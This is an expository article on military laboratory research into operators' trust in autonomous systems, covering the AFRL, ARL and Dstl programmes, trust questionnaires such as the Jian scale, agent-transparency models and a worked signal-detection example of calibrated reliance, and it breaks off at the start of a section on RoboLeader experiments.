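# Military Laboratory Research on Trust in Autonomy and Human-Autonomy Teaming

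## The laboratories, their programmes and the terms they use

Military research on trust in autonomy examines when service personnel are willing to rely on machines that act partly by themselves, and what goes wrong when they rely on them too much or too little. It overlaps heavily with research on human-autonomy teaming, which examines how people and such machines can share a task. Since the 2000s, much of this work has come from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the US Army Research Laboratory (ARL), Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and the Human Factors and Medicine panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization. Civilian psychologists had already spent decades studying how airline pilots and plant operators use automatic systems, and the military programmes adopted much of the psychologists' vocabulary.

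The laboratories studied trust because operators sometimes ignored or switched off machines that would have helped them, and at other times accepted machine output without checking it. *Human-Machine Trust Research*, a briefing by the AFRL psychologist Joseph Lyons (2015), lists both intelligence analysts' resistance to new automated tools and the risk that automation makes its users complacent. It adds that greater complexity might increase distrust. The Army had encountered uncritical reliance in combat in 2003, when Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

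### Terms

Automation is a machine that carries out a fixed function once someone has set it up or triggered it, such as an autopilot that holds a set altitude. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose its own actions, within limits, to reach a goal that people have set. A drone ordered to search a valley has some autonomy if it picks its own route and changes it when cloud descends. Many military systems fall between the two. The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a diving fighter without the pilot's permission, but only to pull up. An agent is software or a robot that senses, decides and acts or advises with some autonomy.

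Trust is willingness to be vulnerable to what another person or a machine does. Lyons took his version of this definition from Roger Mayer and colleagues, who were writing in 1995 about people in organisations. In his wording, the trusting party has little ability to monitor the other. An operator who watches a robot's every move with a thumb over the stop button takes little risk and so shows little trust, however well the robot performs.

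Reliance means that the operator lets the machine act or follows its advice. Lyons treats trust as something that leads to reliance, which is reasonable as a tendency, but either can easily occur without the other. A pilot may leave a safety system on because regulations require it, while doubting that it works. An analyst may trust a target-recognition program and still go through the images by hand because she has the time. A questionnaire about trust and a log of switch settings therefore measure different things, and data from one can't simply be used in place of data from the other.

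Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. Reliability, the share of cases in which the machine is right or works as intended, is only a starting point for calibrating trust, because it is an average. For example, an image classifier might identify vehicles correctly 95 times in 100 over open desert but 60 times in 100 under trees. An analyst who accepts its desert answers and checks its forest ones has calibrated trust. An analyst who knows only the overall figure will trust it too much under trees and too little in the desert.

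Misuse is relying on a machine when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the words these technical senses in 1997. A crew misuses a computer if it fires on an aircraft because the computer has labelled it hostile, despite other evidence. Disuse occurs when a crew mutes a missile warning after a week of false alarms and so misses a real missile. Complacency is failing to check a machine's output because it is usually right. It can lead to misuse, and is more of a danger with reliable machines than with unreliable ones. Nuisance activations are automatic actions that the operator judges unnecessary or too early. Enough of them can lead to disuse by tempting operators to switch the system off.

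In human-autonomy teaming, people and autonomous agents work interdependently, each with a role, towards a shared goal. A robot and a squad are teaming if the robot scouts the back of a building while the squad takes the front, and each adjusts its plan to the other's reports, whereas an engineer who steers a bomb-disposal robot by joystick is using a tool. Researchers often use the term for looser arrangements, and sometimes for experiments in which the "autonomous" partner follows a script or is played by a hidden person.

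Transparency and situation awareness are also easy to confuse. Transparency is how fully an interface shows an agent's plans, reasoning, limits and expected results. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A transparent display does not guarantee situation awareness. It may show a drone's new route and the reason for it, but a busy operator may not look at either.

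### The Air Force Research Laboratory

Most of AFRL's work on trust in the psychological sense comes from the 711th Human Performance Wing, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The wing combines a research arm, the Human Effectiveness Directorate, with the Air Force's school of aerospace medicine. *AFRL's 711th Human Performance Wing welcomes new commander* (Clouse, 2026) reports that the wing has an annual budget of $390 million, of which nearly $127 million goes to science and technology. That portion funds trust research along with the wing's other research on people.

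The Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), also part of AFRL, funds basic research and has a portfolio named Trust and Influence. The wing's scientists compete for that funding. In *Trust Research in AFRL*, Lyons (2021) names four of them, including himself, as leaders of projects in the portfolio. Their subjects include people's biases in judging robots, compliance with a robot's requests and people's mental models of robotic partners.

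His slides also show that the word trust has different meanings within one laboratory. For the Human Performance Wing, it is a psychological state of the operator. The Munitions Directorate used it for the verification and validation of networked weapons, the Aerospace Systems Directorate for the certification of autonomous vehicles, and the Sensors Directorate for trusted data. A document that commits the Air Force to "trusted AI" may therefore not draw on the psychologists' work at all, so tracing the influence of their studies requires more specific evidence than the word.

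The programme began with workshops in 2009 on trust management in cyberspace and on "trust-based vulnerabilities", which included culture and individual differences in suspicion. An internal review of the subject and a workshop on measurement followed in 2010. Autonomous systems first appeared in a workshop title in 2012, at a meeting attended by about 40 people from universities, industry and government. A Basic Research Initiative and several grants followed. A workshop in 2015 dealt with trust in human-agent teams.

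The largest single award recorded here dates from 2016, when the Air Force gave the contractor SRA International $7.5 million to study "the trust calibration process" among pilots, intelligence operators and analysts, and maintenance crews, with work to run until March 2023, according to Defense One's *Air Force explores trust issues among human-robot teams*. The solicitation asked for ways to build the social and emotional side of trust between human teammates into human-robot teams. It is a substantial assumption that what binds people to each other will also help them judge a machine correctly, since an operator can feel loyal to an unreliable robot.

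By 2021 the emphasis had moved towards teaming, which Lyons called an intentional pivot towards Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and weapons across all the services. That year's applied tasks included trust in swarms, in robots and in the F-35's version of Auto-GCAS. The two new tasks were transparency in machine-learning systems and the effect of synthetic teammates (software that fills a crew position) on trust across several teams.

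### The Army Research Laboratory

The Army funded human-robot research through the 2010s in its Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a consortium of universities and companies, and then made teaming the subject of a flagship programme, the Human Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program. In the Army Research Laboratory's press release *Researchers strive to make AI a Soldiers' trusted ally* (2020), the programme's manager, Amar Marathe, argued that AI handles large volumes of data fast but tends to fail when its surroundings change, whereas people are slower and adapt better. Although trust is in the headline, the project teams worked on shared understanding, coordination of action and rapid adaptation, with Carnegie Mellon, Columbia and MIT as university partners.

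Unlike much of the Air Force's basic work, the programme had a customer from the start. Marathe's group worked with the Army's engineering centres for ground vehicles and armaments, and aimed its work at the Next Generation Combat Vehicle and at squads and platoons on foot. In a 2020 press release, the laboratory said it was already putting its tools for explaining a machine's behaviour into prototype vehicles. The press release is the only source for that claim.

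### Dstl and the NATO panel

Britain formed Dstl in 2001, when it privatised most of its Defence Evaluation and Research Agency as the company QinetiQ and kept the rest in government. Dstl's *From bomb-proof pants to laser weapons* reports about 4,800 staff at two main sites, Porton Down and Portsdown Hill. The Ministry of Defence funds Dstl, which places a good deal of work with companies and universities.

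Dstl studies trust partly for reasons of assurance and law. *Robotics and autonomous systems*, a Dstl guidance page published in 2021 and updated in 2022, lists "Consent, trust and confidence" as a capability area, which it explains as assured systems that match British ethics and do no inadvertent harm. It lists human-machine teaming separately. Trust in this sense is closer to a property that a system gains by passing checks than to an operator's attitude, although a soldier's willingness to use the system obviously depends on both. The page also commits Dstl to humans always keeping "overarching meaningful control" of AI, which an operator would defeat by accepting every recommendation unread.

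NATO's panel has no laboratory of its own. Member nations propose task groups, send their own scientists and pay them. A group usually works for about three years and ends with a report. The American and British researchers who run national programmes often sit in these groups, so a NATO report that agrees with AFRL or Dstl is seldom independent confirmation. NATO's own reason for the work is that allies who operate together need some common idea of what each other's machines will do and how much the operators depend on them.

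### From a finding to a fielded system

The Pentagon's budget labels research money with a code such as 6.1, in which the 6 stands for research and development and the digit after the point for the stage. Basic research (6.1) seeks knowledge without a particular product in mind, such as whether people judge a robot's breach of integrity as they would a colleague's. Applied research (6.2) looks for ways to meet a recognised military need, and includes the Air Force's 2021 tasks on swarms and collision avoidance. Advanced technology development (6.3) funds prototypes that troops can try in the field or in realistic simulation. Later stages fund the engineering of particular systems with larger sums, which acquisition offices control and laboratories generally do not.

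A requirement is a stated property that a system must have before a force buys or accepts it, ideally with a measurable threshold. An example would be "The display shall warn the pilot at least two seconds before the aircraft pulls up." Doctrine is a force's official written guidance on how it fights and operates. An example would be "Aircrew keep the system on during low-level training."

Suppose a laboratory finds that soldiers step in too late when a robotic vehicle halts, because they cannot see why it stopped. An office that writes requirements has to turn this finding into a requirement for the vehicle, such as that the interface must show the cause of a stop within one second. A programme office then puts the requirement into a contract, the manufacturer builds the vehicle to meet it, and developmental testers check whether the vehicle meets the one-second limit. Operational testers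 then have ordinary soldiers use the vehicle in conditions close to those in the field. If it passes, the Army issues it and writes training and doctrine for its use.

A finding can be lost at any step, and an obvious weak point is the first, when it is translated into a requirement. Trust is an attitude, so "Soldiers shall trust the vehicle" gives a tester very little to measure, and a vehicle could meet it even if soldiers trusted it more than they should. Findings about what a display must show, or how early a warning must come, are much easier to turn into requirements.

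Laboratories sometimes work on systems already in service. Lyons writes that his group worked with engineers to improve Auto-GCAS while the Air Force was flying it, and he names the F-35 Joint Program Office among his partners.

In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised the staged model itself, complaining of a system that works "as if technology matured on a predictable conveyor belt" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AFRL Restructures amid Pentagon's Innovation Reform Effort*). The laboratories have been reorganising since then.

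### The programmes and their state in 2026

In April 2026, AFRL announced its biggest reorganisation in nearly 30 years, merging eleven organisations into seven. AFRL (2026) placed human effectiveness projects from the 711th Human Performance Wing in a new Foundational Technology Directorate, alongside materials research and AFOSR, which keeps its name, but said the wing continues its missions within its current structure. It is unclear whether the trust researchers now answer to the wing or to the new directorate. AFRL is the only source for its promise that there will be no involuntary job cuts, relocations or closures. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AFRL will judge the new structure mainly by how long technology takes to mature and how fast it reaches acquisition offices. Research findings such as when pilots over-rely on a display would hardly affect either measure.

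The Army has changed the command above its laboratory twice in a year. In February 2026 ARL's parent, the Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM), came under a new Futures and Concepts Command, which the U.S. Army described as its primary organisation for concepts, experiments, requirements and research. Formally, that put researchers and the people who write requirements under one general. In October, as Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army's FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command* reported, the Army's acting chief of staff renamed the command and announced that it would consolidate DEVCOM's work with that of four other organisations. He also assigned it to develop autonomous formations for the Army's corps.

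ARL still exists, and in November 2026 its home page still carried the DEVCOM name and listed "Humans in Complex Systems" among eleven research competencies. Kimberly Ploskonka became acting director in June and, according to the Army Research Laboratory (2026), is drawing up a new strategy and wants the laboratory's research to support the Army's wider transformation. The Human Autonomy Teaming programme was running in April 2025, when the Army Research Laboratory's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) described a software toolkit with which soldiers plan a robot's mission, review it and find out where and why the robot deviated. Vance (2026), in *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*, reported a further showcase of soldier-machine teaming that September, though such a trade report gives little information about the budget behind it.

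Dstl's position is less settled. It has belonged to the National Armaments Director Group, the ministry's new procurement and research organisation, since April 2025. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review proposed a Defence Research and Evaluation organisation. Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025) reproduces a September answer in which the minister Luke Pollard said that the ministry had not decided what form the new organisation would take and might keep the Dstl name. The Defence and Security Accelerator, which ran open competitions for Dstl, became part of a new body, UK Defence Innovation, in July 2025. techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025) gives that body's protected budget as £400 million a year.

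Arab48 (2026), in an Arabic-language article on the restructuring of Porton Down, also reported a senior insider's account of a programme to remove hundreds of posts and make staff reapply for their jobs, with staff engagement at a record low of 43%. The ministry had recorded no compulsory redundancies and said that the laboratory was meeting its main security requirements. The account is second-hand and anonymous, and it does not single out human-factors work. The UK government has also promised £580 million over four years for Dstl's infrastructure, with a laboratory for biological threats as the main item (*New world-leading lab to be built at secretive UK research site*). Work on trust has continued. A news list that accompanies Dstl's *Ensuring the future of UK radar measurement capability* includes a British-American trial, in March 2026, on what it would take for medics to delegate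 high-stakes decisions to AI.

| Date | Body | Programme or event | State in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s onwards | NATO panel | Fixed-term task groups that the member nations staff | Each ends with its report | |
| 2001 | Dstl | Foundation, after the part-privatisation of its predecessor | In the National Armaments Director Group since April 2025 | Dstl; Parallel Parliament |
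| 2009 | AFRL, AFOSR | Workshops on trust in cyberspace and on trust-based vulnerabilities | Complete | Lyons |
| 2010 | AFRL, AFOSR | Internal review of trust research; workshop on measurement | Complete | Lyons |
| 2010s | ARL | Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance | Complete | |
| 2012 | AFRL, AFOSR | Workshop on trust in autonomous systems, then grants | Complete | Lyons |
| 2015 | AFRL, AFOSR | Workshop on trust in human-agent teams | Complete | Lyons |
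| 2015–2018 | AFRL | Field study of pilots and Auto-GCAS | Complete | Lyons |
| 2016–2023 | AFRL | $7.5 million contract on trust calibration | Planned end date, March 2023, has passed | Defense One |
| Active in 2021 | AFOSR | Trust and Influence portfolio | AFOSR moved to the Foundational Technology Directorate in April 2026 and kept its name | Lyons; Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Active in 2021 | AFRL | Applied tasks on trust in machines and on teaming | Human effectiveness projects realigned to the same directorate | Lyons; AFRL |
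| By 2020 | ARL | Human Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program | Running in April 2025; the command above the laboratory reorganised in 2026 | Army Research Laboratory; Defense Daily |
| By 2021 | Dstl | Capability areas for trust and for human-machine teaming | Joint trial with the US on medics and AI in March 2026 | Dstl; Dstl |

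## Models and questionnaires for describing and measuring trust

Laboratories most often measure operators' trust with a questionnaire of 12 statements known as the Jian scale. A group at the State University of New York at Buffalo developed it between April 1996 and February 1997 for the Air Force Research Laboratory's Human Effectiveness Directorate, in a project on crew systems for information warfare. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) sets out the method and the statements. Researchers usually cite the 2000 journal version by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury.

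### How the Buffalo group built the Jian scale

Earlier researchers had based their trust questionnaires on theory, but the Buffalo group wanted to start from what people mean by "trust." It also wanted to test the assumptions that distrust is simply the opposite of trust and that trust in a machine resembles trust in a person.

In the first of three stages, seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and distrust in their own words and judged whether each of 138 words, taken from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, was related to trust. Additions and deletions left 96 words. Next, 120 people from the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some rated the words for automated systems, some for other people, and some for trust in general. Finally, 30 participants rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of the 30 words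 most closely related to trust or distrust. A cluster analysis, which groups items by how similar people judge them to be, sorted the words for automated systems into 12 groups, and the researchers wrote one statement for each.

Operators rate each of the 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five are negative: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded manner, the operator is suspicious of its intent, action or outputs, the operator is wary of it, and its actions will have a harmful outcome. The other seven are positive: the operator is confident in the system, the system provides security, has integrity, is dependable and is reliable, and the operator can trust it and is familiar with it. Researchers normally reverse the five negative scores, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and combine all 12 into one figure.

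Some of the statements are odd to apply to a machine because the words behind them came largely from the vocabulary of human relationships. For example, "The system is reliable" stands for a cluster of words that also included honesty, friendship and love.

Nobody in the three stages used or watched a machine. The Buffalo group called its scale "proposed" and described how to validate it by degrading a system's performance and checking that operators rely on the system less and rate it lower. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert-reviewed entry in a catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction, scores the original work at 46% on a checklist of good practice. The reviewers found no definition of trust and no test of the scale's consistency or validity. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements or only the single words.

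The group's conclusion about distrust also has a weak basis. The group inferred that trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension because, for automated systems, the words' average trust and distrust ratings correlated at −0.95. But this correlation across words shows only that a word which strongly suggests trust also strongly suggests a lack of distrust, as one would expect for any pair of antonyms. It doesn't show whether a soldier who has high trust in a particular robot must also have low distrust of it.

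### One score or two

Later analyses of completed questionnaires have mostly found two dimensions. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) pooled 503 Jian questionnaires from 91 people, each of whom had taken part in one of six ARL simulation experiments that involved looking for targets with an agent's help and supervising a vehicle. Factor analysis, which looks for the few underlying dimensions that could produce the pattern of answers, put the five negative statements on one dimension and the seven positive ones on the other. With the negative items reversed, the two dimensions correlated at 0.56, so they are related but far from identical. Randall Spain and colleagues had found the same two dimensions with 60 students in 2008, and Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues found them again in a pre-registered online experiment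 in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI.

Scoring trust and distrust separately can make a practical difference. Wright and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 20 people classified simulated persons as threats or not, with an agent that revealed more or less of its reasoning. The combined score dropped significantly in a condition where participants had to fill in the agent's missing reasoning themselves. Scored separately, average trust was 4.50 in that condition and 5.16 in the preceding one, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while distrust did not change significantly. The participants had apparently lost some confidence in the agent without coming to see it as harmful or deceptive. A designer would want to know this, but the combined score does not show it.

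The two dimensions may not be two separate attitudes. The form lists all the negative statements first, and people often answer negatively worded items differently from positive ones whatever the subject, which can produce a second factor by itself. Data cleaning may have had the opposite effect, making the dimensions look less distinct. Wright and colleagues removed questionnaires as contradictory when the answers to the negative and positive statements largely matched. Some of these were surely filled in carelessly, but an operator who both trusts and distrusts an agent would also give matching answers.

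Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested the scale for bias in 2019 and reported in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that it also skews towards positive ratings. A score above the midpoint therefore doesn't establish that operators trust a system. Comparisons between two versions of a system are safer, since the skew should affect both.

Comparing results between laboratories is harder, because two studies that report a rise in trust may not have measured the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the Jian scale with a theory-based scale by Eric Chancey and colleagues, and concluded that the two measure different things. Researchers also reword the Jian scale, drop items or change the response format, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes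 easily undo a survey's validation.

### Suspicion and the perfect automation schema

The Jian scale treats suspicion as a form of distrust, because participants in the scale's development judged the words to be similar. Psychologists working with AFRL came to regard suspicion as a separate state. Philip Bobko, Alex Barelka and Leanne Hirshfield proposed in 2014 that a suspicious person is uncertain, is thinking hard about the uncertainty, and thinks somebody may mean harm, all at once.

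Suspicion differs from distrust because a suspicious person has not yet made up her mind. If a map shows a friendly convoy in the middle of a lake, an operator who distrusts the map ignores it, while a suspicious operator radios the convoy, looks for other errors and wonders whether someone has broken into the network. These checks take attention away from her other work, but the Air Force would want her to make them if an enemy had tampered with the map. On the Jian scale, her suspicion simply lowers the total. Distinguishing suspicion from distrust matters more in military settings than in most others because an adversary may be deliberately feeding the machine false data.

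A second line of work concerns what people expect of machines before using them. In 2002 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, including an Army researcher, suggested that many people have a "perfect automation schema", a mental template in which machines work almost flawlessly. A machine's error would then damage trust more than the same error by a person, because people expect other people to make mistakes.

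Stephanie Merritt and colleagues turned the idea into a questionnaire, which they first reported to AFRL in 2012 and published in 2015. One part measures high expectations, such as a belief that automated systems rarely err, and the other measures all-or-none thinking, the belief that a system either works perfectly or is useless. In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and rated their trust. Scores on the two parts hardly correlated. Participants who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, but those who scored higher on high expectations did not.

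Merritt's result narrows the original theory, because optimism about machines does not seem to make trust collapse. A briefing that only lowers recruits' expectations may therefore do little good. A briefing that explains how a classifier can fail under trees and still be useful over desert at least addresses the right belief, though Merritt's two studies did not test any training.

### What a machine should show its operator

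Questionnaires can reveal that trust is too high or too low, but they do little to help designers correct it. Several defence laboratories have therefore developed models of what an agent's interface should show.

The Army's is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed it at ARL and the University of Central Florida with money from a Pentagon autonomy programme. They started from Mica Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, which runs from perception through comprehension to projection. They also drew on advice from the engineer John Lee that a display should make visible an automated system's purpose, its process and its performance. The model sorts what the interface shows into three levels:

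- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen: the consequences, the chance of success, and how uncertain the prediction is.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone leaves its planned route. A level 1 display would show the new route round the north side of a ridge. Level 2 would add that the drone is avoiding cloud and has fuel for only one detour. Level 3 would add that the drone is predicted to arrive four minutes late, with a 70% chance of still finding the target, and that this estimate relies on an old weather forecast.

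In Endsley's account, each level depends on the one below, but the SAT levels are separable. An operator with seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and its likely result. More information also gives the operator more to read. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent do some of the calculation, such as working out the odds of success, and that designers combine information in a single graphic.

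A transparent interface is meant to improve performance by showing the operator how well the agent is doing, so that the operator adjusts their trust to match, accepts good proposals and rejects bad ones. Chen and colleagues state that trust need not rise with transparency, because an operator ought to trust an agent less if the interface reveals that it is unreliable. A higher trust score in simulator experiments on the SAT model therefore counts as a success only if the agent's reliability justified it.

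The Army later extended the model to cover communication in both directions between human and agent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) argues that as agents change from tools into teammates, they also need to know what the human is doing and why. For example, an agent might plan a route under three constraints without having seen an intelligence report that one of them no longer applies. An operator who can see the constraints can tell the agent to drop the obsolete one. The interface therefore has to accept corrections as well as give explanations. It should also show what the agent believes its human teammates are doing, so that they can correct that too.

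At the time, this was more of a plan than a finding. On a simulated supply robot, the researchers had displayed how the robot interpreted its squad's actions, but had not yet added controls for the squad to change the robot's priorities. Unlike the one-way model, the two-way model also requires people to share their reasoning. An agent can show its reasoning automatically, but a person has to spend time explaining theirs unless sensors infer it, and the inference may be wrong.

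In 2013, AFRL psychologist Joseph Lyons proposed a two-way model of what a robot should convey to people. One half covers the robot and its surroundings: its purpose, its current task and progress, how it reaches decisions, and conditions such as terrain or weather. The other half covers the robot's awareness of the human, including who is currently responsible for which task and whether the human seems tired, stressed or overloaded. The model puts less emphasis on prediction than SAT does and more on the division of labour. Even if a robot explains its route perfectly, the squad may not know whether the robot or a soldier is supposed to be watching the rear.

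IMPACTS is a model of trust that Ming Hou and colleagues at Defence Research and Development Canada published in 2021. It holds that an agent should share its human partner's goals (intention), behave in ways people can monitor and measure (measurability), perform dependably (performance), adapt to changing conditions and to its partner (adaptivity), exchange information in both directions (communication), make its reasoning visible (transparency), and resist interference (security). Several of these qualities describe whether an agent deserves trust, regardless of how the operator feels about it. Including security is useful because an operator may be unable to tell from a well-designed display that an enemy has altered the data behind it.

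These models list the kinds of information a system should show its crew, but they do not specify how quickly a reason must appear or how accurate a prediction must be. An office that wants to base a requirement on them has to find those thresholds by experiment, for its own vehicle and crew.

### A worked example of calibration

Chen and colleagues' 2014 report classified operators' decisions using signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish signal from noise separately from how readily they report a signal. Accepting a correct recommendation is a hit, accepting a wrong one is a false alarm, rejecting a correct one is a miss, and rejecting a wrong one is a correct rejection. Misuse therefore produces false alarms, and disuse produces misses.

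Take an agent that makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and two operators who each see all of them.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 14 | 4 |
| Total accepted | 90 | 76 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 6 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 88 |
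| Hit rate | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.12 | 2.12 |

Operator A relies on the agent more than Operator B, with 90 acceptances against 76, but makes fewer correct decisions. Adding hits and correct rejections gives 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions for A and 72 + 16 = 88 for B. An operator who accepted everything without reading it would make 80 correct decisions, so A's judgement adds only two to the agent's own record, while B's adds eight.

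Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well an operator separates the right recommendations from the wrong ones. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For A this is 1.645 − 0.524 = 1.12. For B it is 1.282 − (−0.842) = 2.12. An operator who accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rate would score zero.

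The same z values also give the operator's general readiness to accept recommendations, known as the criterion, which is minus half their sum. The criterion is −1.08 for A and −0.22 for B, and a more negative value means a stronger tendency to accept. Raw reliance depends on both this tendency and the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. For example, an operator C might accept 76 recommendations, as B does, but nearly at random, so that 61 of them are right and 15 wrong, and make only 66 correct decisions. B and C would look identical in a log that recorded only the number of acceptances.

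The example assumes that an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation then makes the right decision. Chen and colleagues allow for an operator who correctly overrides the agent but makes a different mistake. If that happened in half of the correct rejections, A would finish with 79 correct decisions and B with 80. Recognizing that the agent is wrong helps little if the operator has no better answer. The totals also give every mistake the same weight. If the recommendations were to open fire, A's 14 wrong acceptances would be far worse than B's 8 needless refusals.

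B's false-alarm rate is also imprecise because it rests on only 20 wrong recommendations. Accepting 4 of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%. An agent that was right 99 times in 100 would need about 2,000 trials to produce 20 errors, so experimenters tend to script errors at a much higher rate than a fielded system would have. Operators may be more watchful with an agent that fails one time in five than with one that hardly ever fails. A high d′ suggests calibrated trust, but d′ describes behaviour, and an operator may also get a high value by ignoring the agent and working out each answer independently.

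### Where questionnaires and behaviour diverge

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no link between military aviators' scores on trust questionnaires and how much they used automation, although such a link would be expected if trust leads to reliance. The researchers worked at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, which is separate from ARL. Seventeen active-duty aviators each completed four trials of a computer task in which they handled several flight-like duties at once. They could hand these duties over to automation that was set to be right 70% or 90% of the time. The aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general propensity to trust technology, and the Jian scale after each trial.

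The aviators' general propensity to trust predicted their score on the Jian trust questionnaire, but neither measure predicted how they used the automation, whereas task type and workload did. They were more likely to turn the automation on unprompted for tracking and resource management, and more likely to follow a prompt to use it when they reported a higher mental workload. Greater use was associated with better performance scores, by about one point for every 10% increase, but not with lower perceived workload.

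Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour and conclude that self-report alone is not enough to predict use. The conclusion is sensible, but a study of only 17 people could easily miss a moderate link between trust and use. Their behavioural measures also count how much the aviators used the automation without separating when it was right from when it was wrong. As with operators B and C, the measures therefore do not show whether the aviators relied on it at the right moments.

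Other weaknesses come from how people fill in questionnaires. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* that people may give answers they think will look good. Soldiers may be especially prone to this when their commander has championed the system. Repeating a questionnaire probably makes the answers worse. In one of the ARL experiments that Wright and colleagues pooled, the researchers administered the Jian scale 22 times, and 95 of the 308 questionnaires were unusable. Some of the 95 came from the researchers' stand-ins for absent participants, so the figure overstates how careless the participants were.

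A questionnaire at the end of a trial gives one score for a period in which trust may have risen, collapsed and recovered. Hartzler, who works with AFRL's 711th Human Performance Wing, and Scielzo developed a rating that operators give in real time, so that researchers can compare it with physiological recordings from the same moments. However, asking for a rating interrupts the work and may remind the operator to check the machine.

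Researchers also doubt that the older scales fit teams. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from the concern that surveys written for trust between people, or for trust in automation, may miss what is particular to a team of people and automation. The Jian scale, for instance, has no statement about whether the agent will do its share of the work or warn a teammate in time. The paper should be read with its corrigendum, published in the same proceedings volume.

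### The Army's Trust Toolkit

ARL addresses these weaknesses by measuring trust in several ways at once. *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Andrea Krausman and colleagues, 2022) sets out five kinds of measure: questionnaires, communication within the team, physiology such as heart rate and breathing, behaviour such as eye movements and use of the interface, and facial expression. The plan combines them because questionnaires give the operator's own view but only now and then, whereas sensors and communication logs run continuously without interrupting anyone. If several measures change together, researchers have better grounds for believing that trust has changed.

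The software that followed is narrower in scope. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a first version with two working modules. One offers about 40 questionnaires and other self-report measures, including the Jian scale, a 40-item scale for robots, and general measures of people's propensity to trust. The other records who in a crew spoke to whom, when and on which radio network, draws these exchanges as a network, and counts words by category. In a demonstration, one crew member accounted for 92% of the traffic on the command network over 23 seconds. This might mean that the others trusted him to take charge, or equally that he was a commander giving orders. The word counts depend on transcripts, and automatic speech recognition was inaccurate in earlier ARL experiments.

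Army researchers disagree about using physiological measures of trust. ARL teams have found that heart rate, breathing and pupil size correlate with trust in simulated human-autonomy teams. Ranes and colleagues left such measures out of their study of aviators, arguing that they register arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. The two positions are compatible, since a correlation in one simulation does not show that heart rate would distinguish low trust from ordinary stress. The objection is especially relevant to a tool intended for combat vehicles, because a crew's heart rates will rise under fire whether or not they trust their robot.

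Neubauer and colleagues intend the toolkit for vehicle commanders and commanding officers as well as researchers. Its display colours a crew member's trust green when it is high, yellow or orange when it is medium, and red when it is low. A commander could easily read this to mean that more trust is better. Operator A, who accepted 14 wrong recommendations, might well appear in a deeper green than operator B. The developers recognise this problem and plan a further module that recommends when to intervene. They say red may then have to mark trust that is too high as well as too low. To do this, the software would need data on how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand, which none of the toolkit's five kinds of measure records. The Pentagon's later centre for calibrated trust faced the same difficulty when it set out to measure trust in armed systems.

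## Simulator experiments on explaining an agent's plans and reasoning

The SAT model predicts that operators will judge an agent's proposals better if the interface also shows why the agent made them and what it expects to happen. From 2014, ARL and the University of Central Florida tested this prediction with three simulated agents. RoboLeader recommended routes to the commander of a convoy. IMPACT is a control station from which one person directs several uncrewed vehicles by calling up preset plays, and its agent recommended plans for missions such as defending a base. IMPACT is not the same as IMPACTS, the Canadian model of trust. The Autonomous Squad Member was a small robot that accompanied infantry.

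In the RoboLeader and IMPACT experiments, participants had to accept or reject recommendations, so the researchers could measure reliance. Participants in the Autonomous Squad Member experiments only watched the robot and answered questions about it, so those experiments provide evidence about trust and situation awareness but not about whether people would have used the robot well.

### RoboLeader

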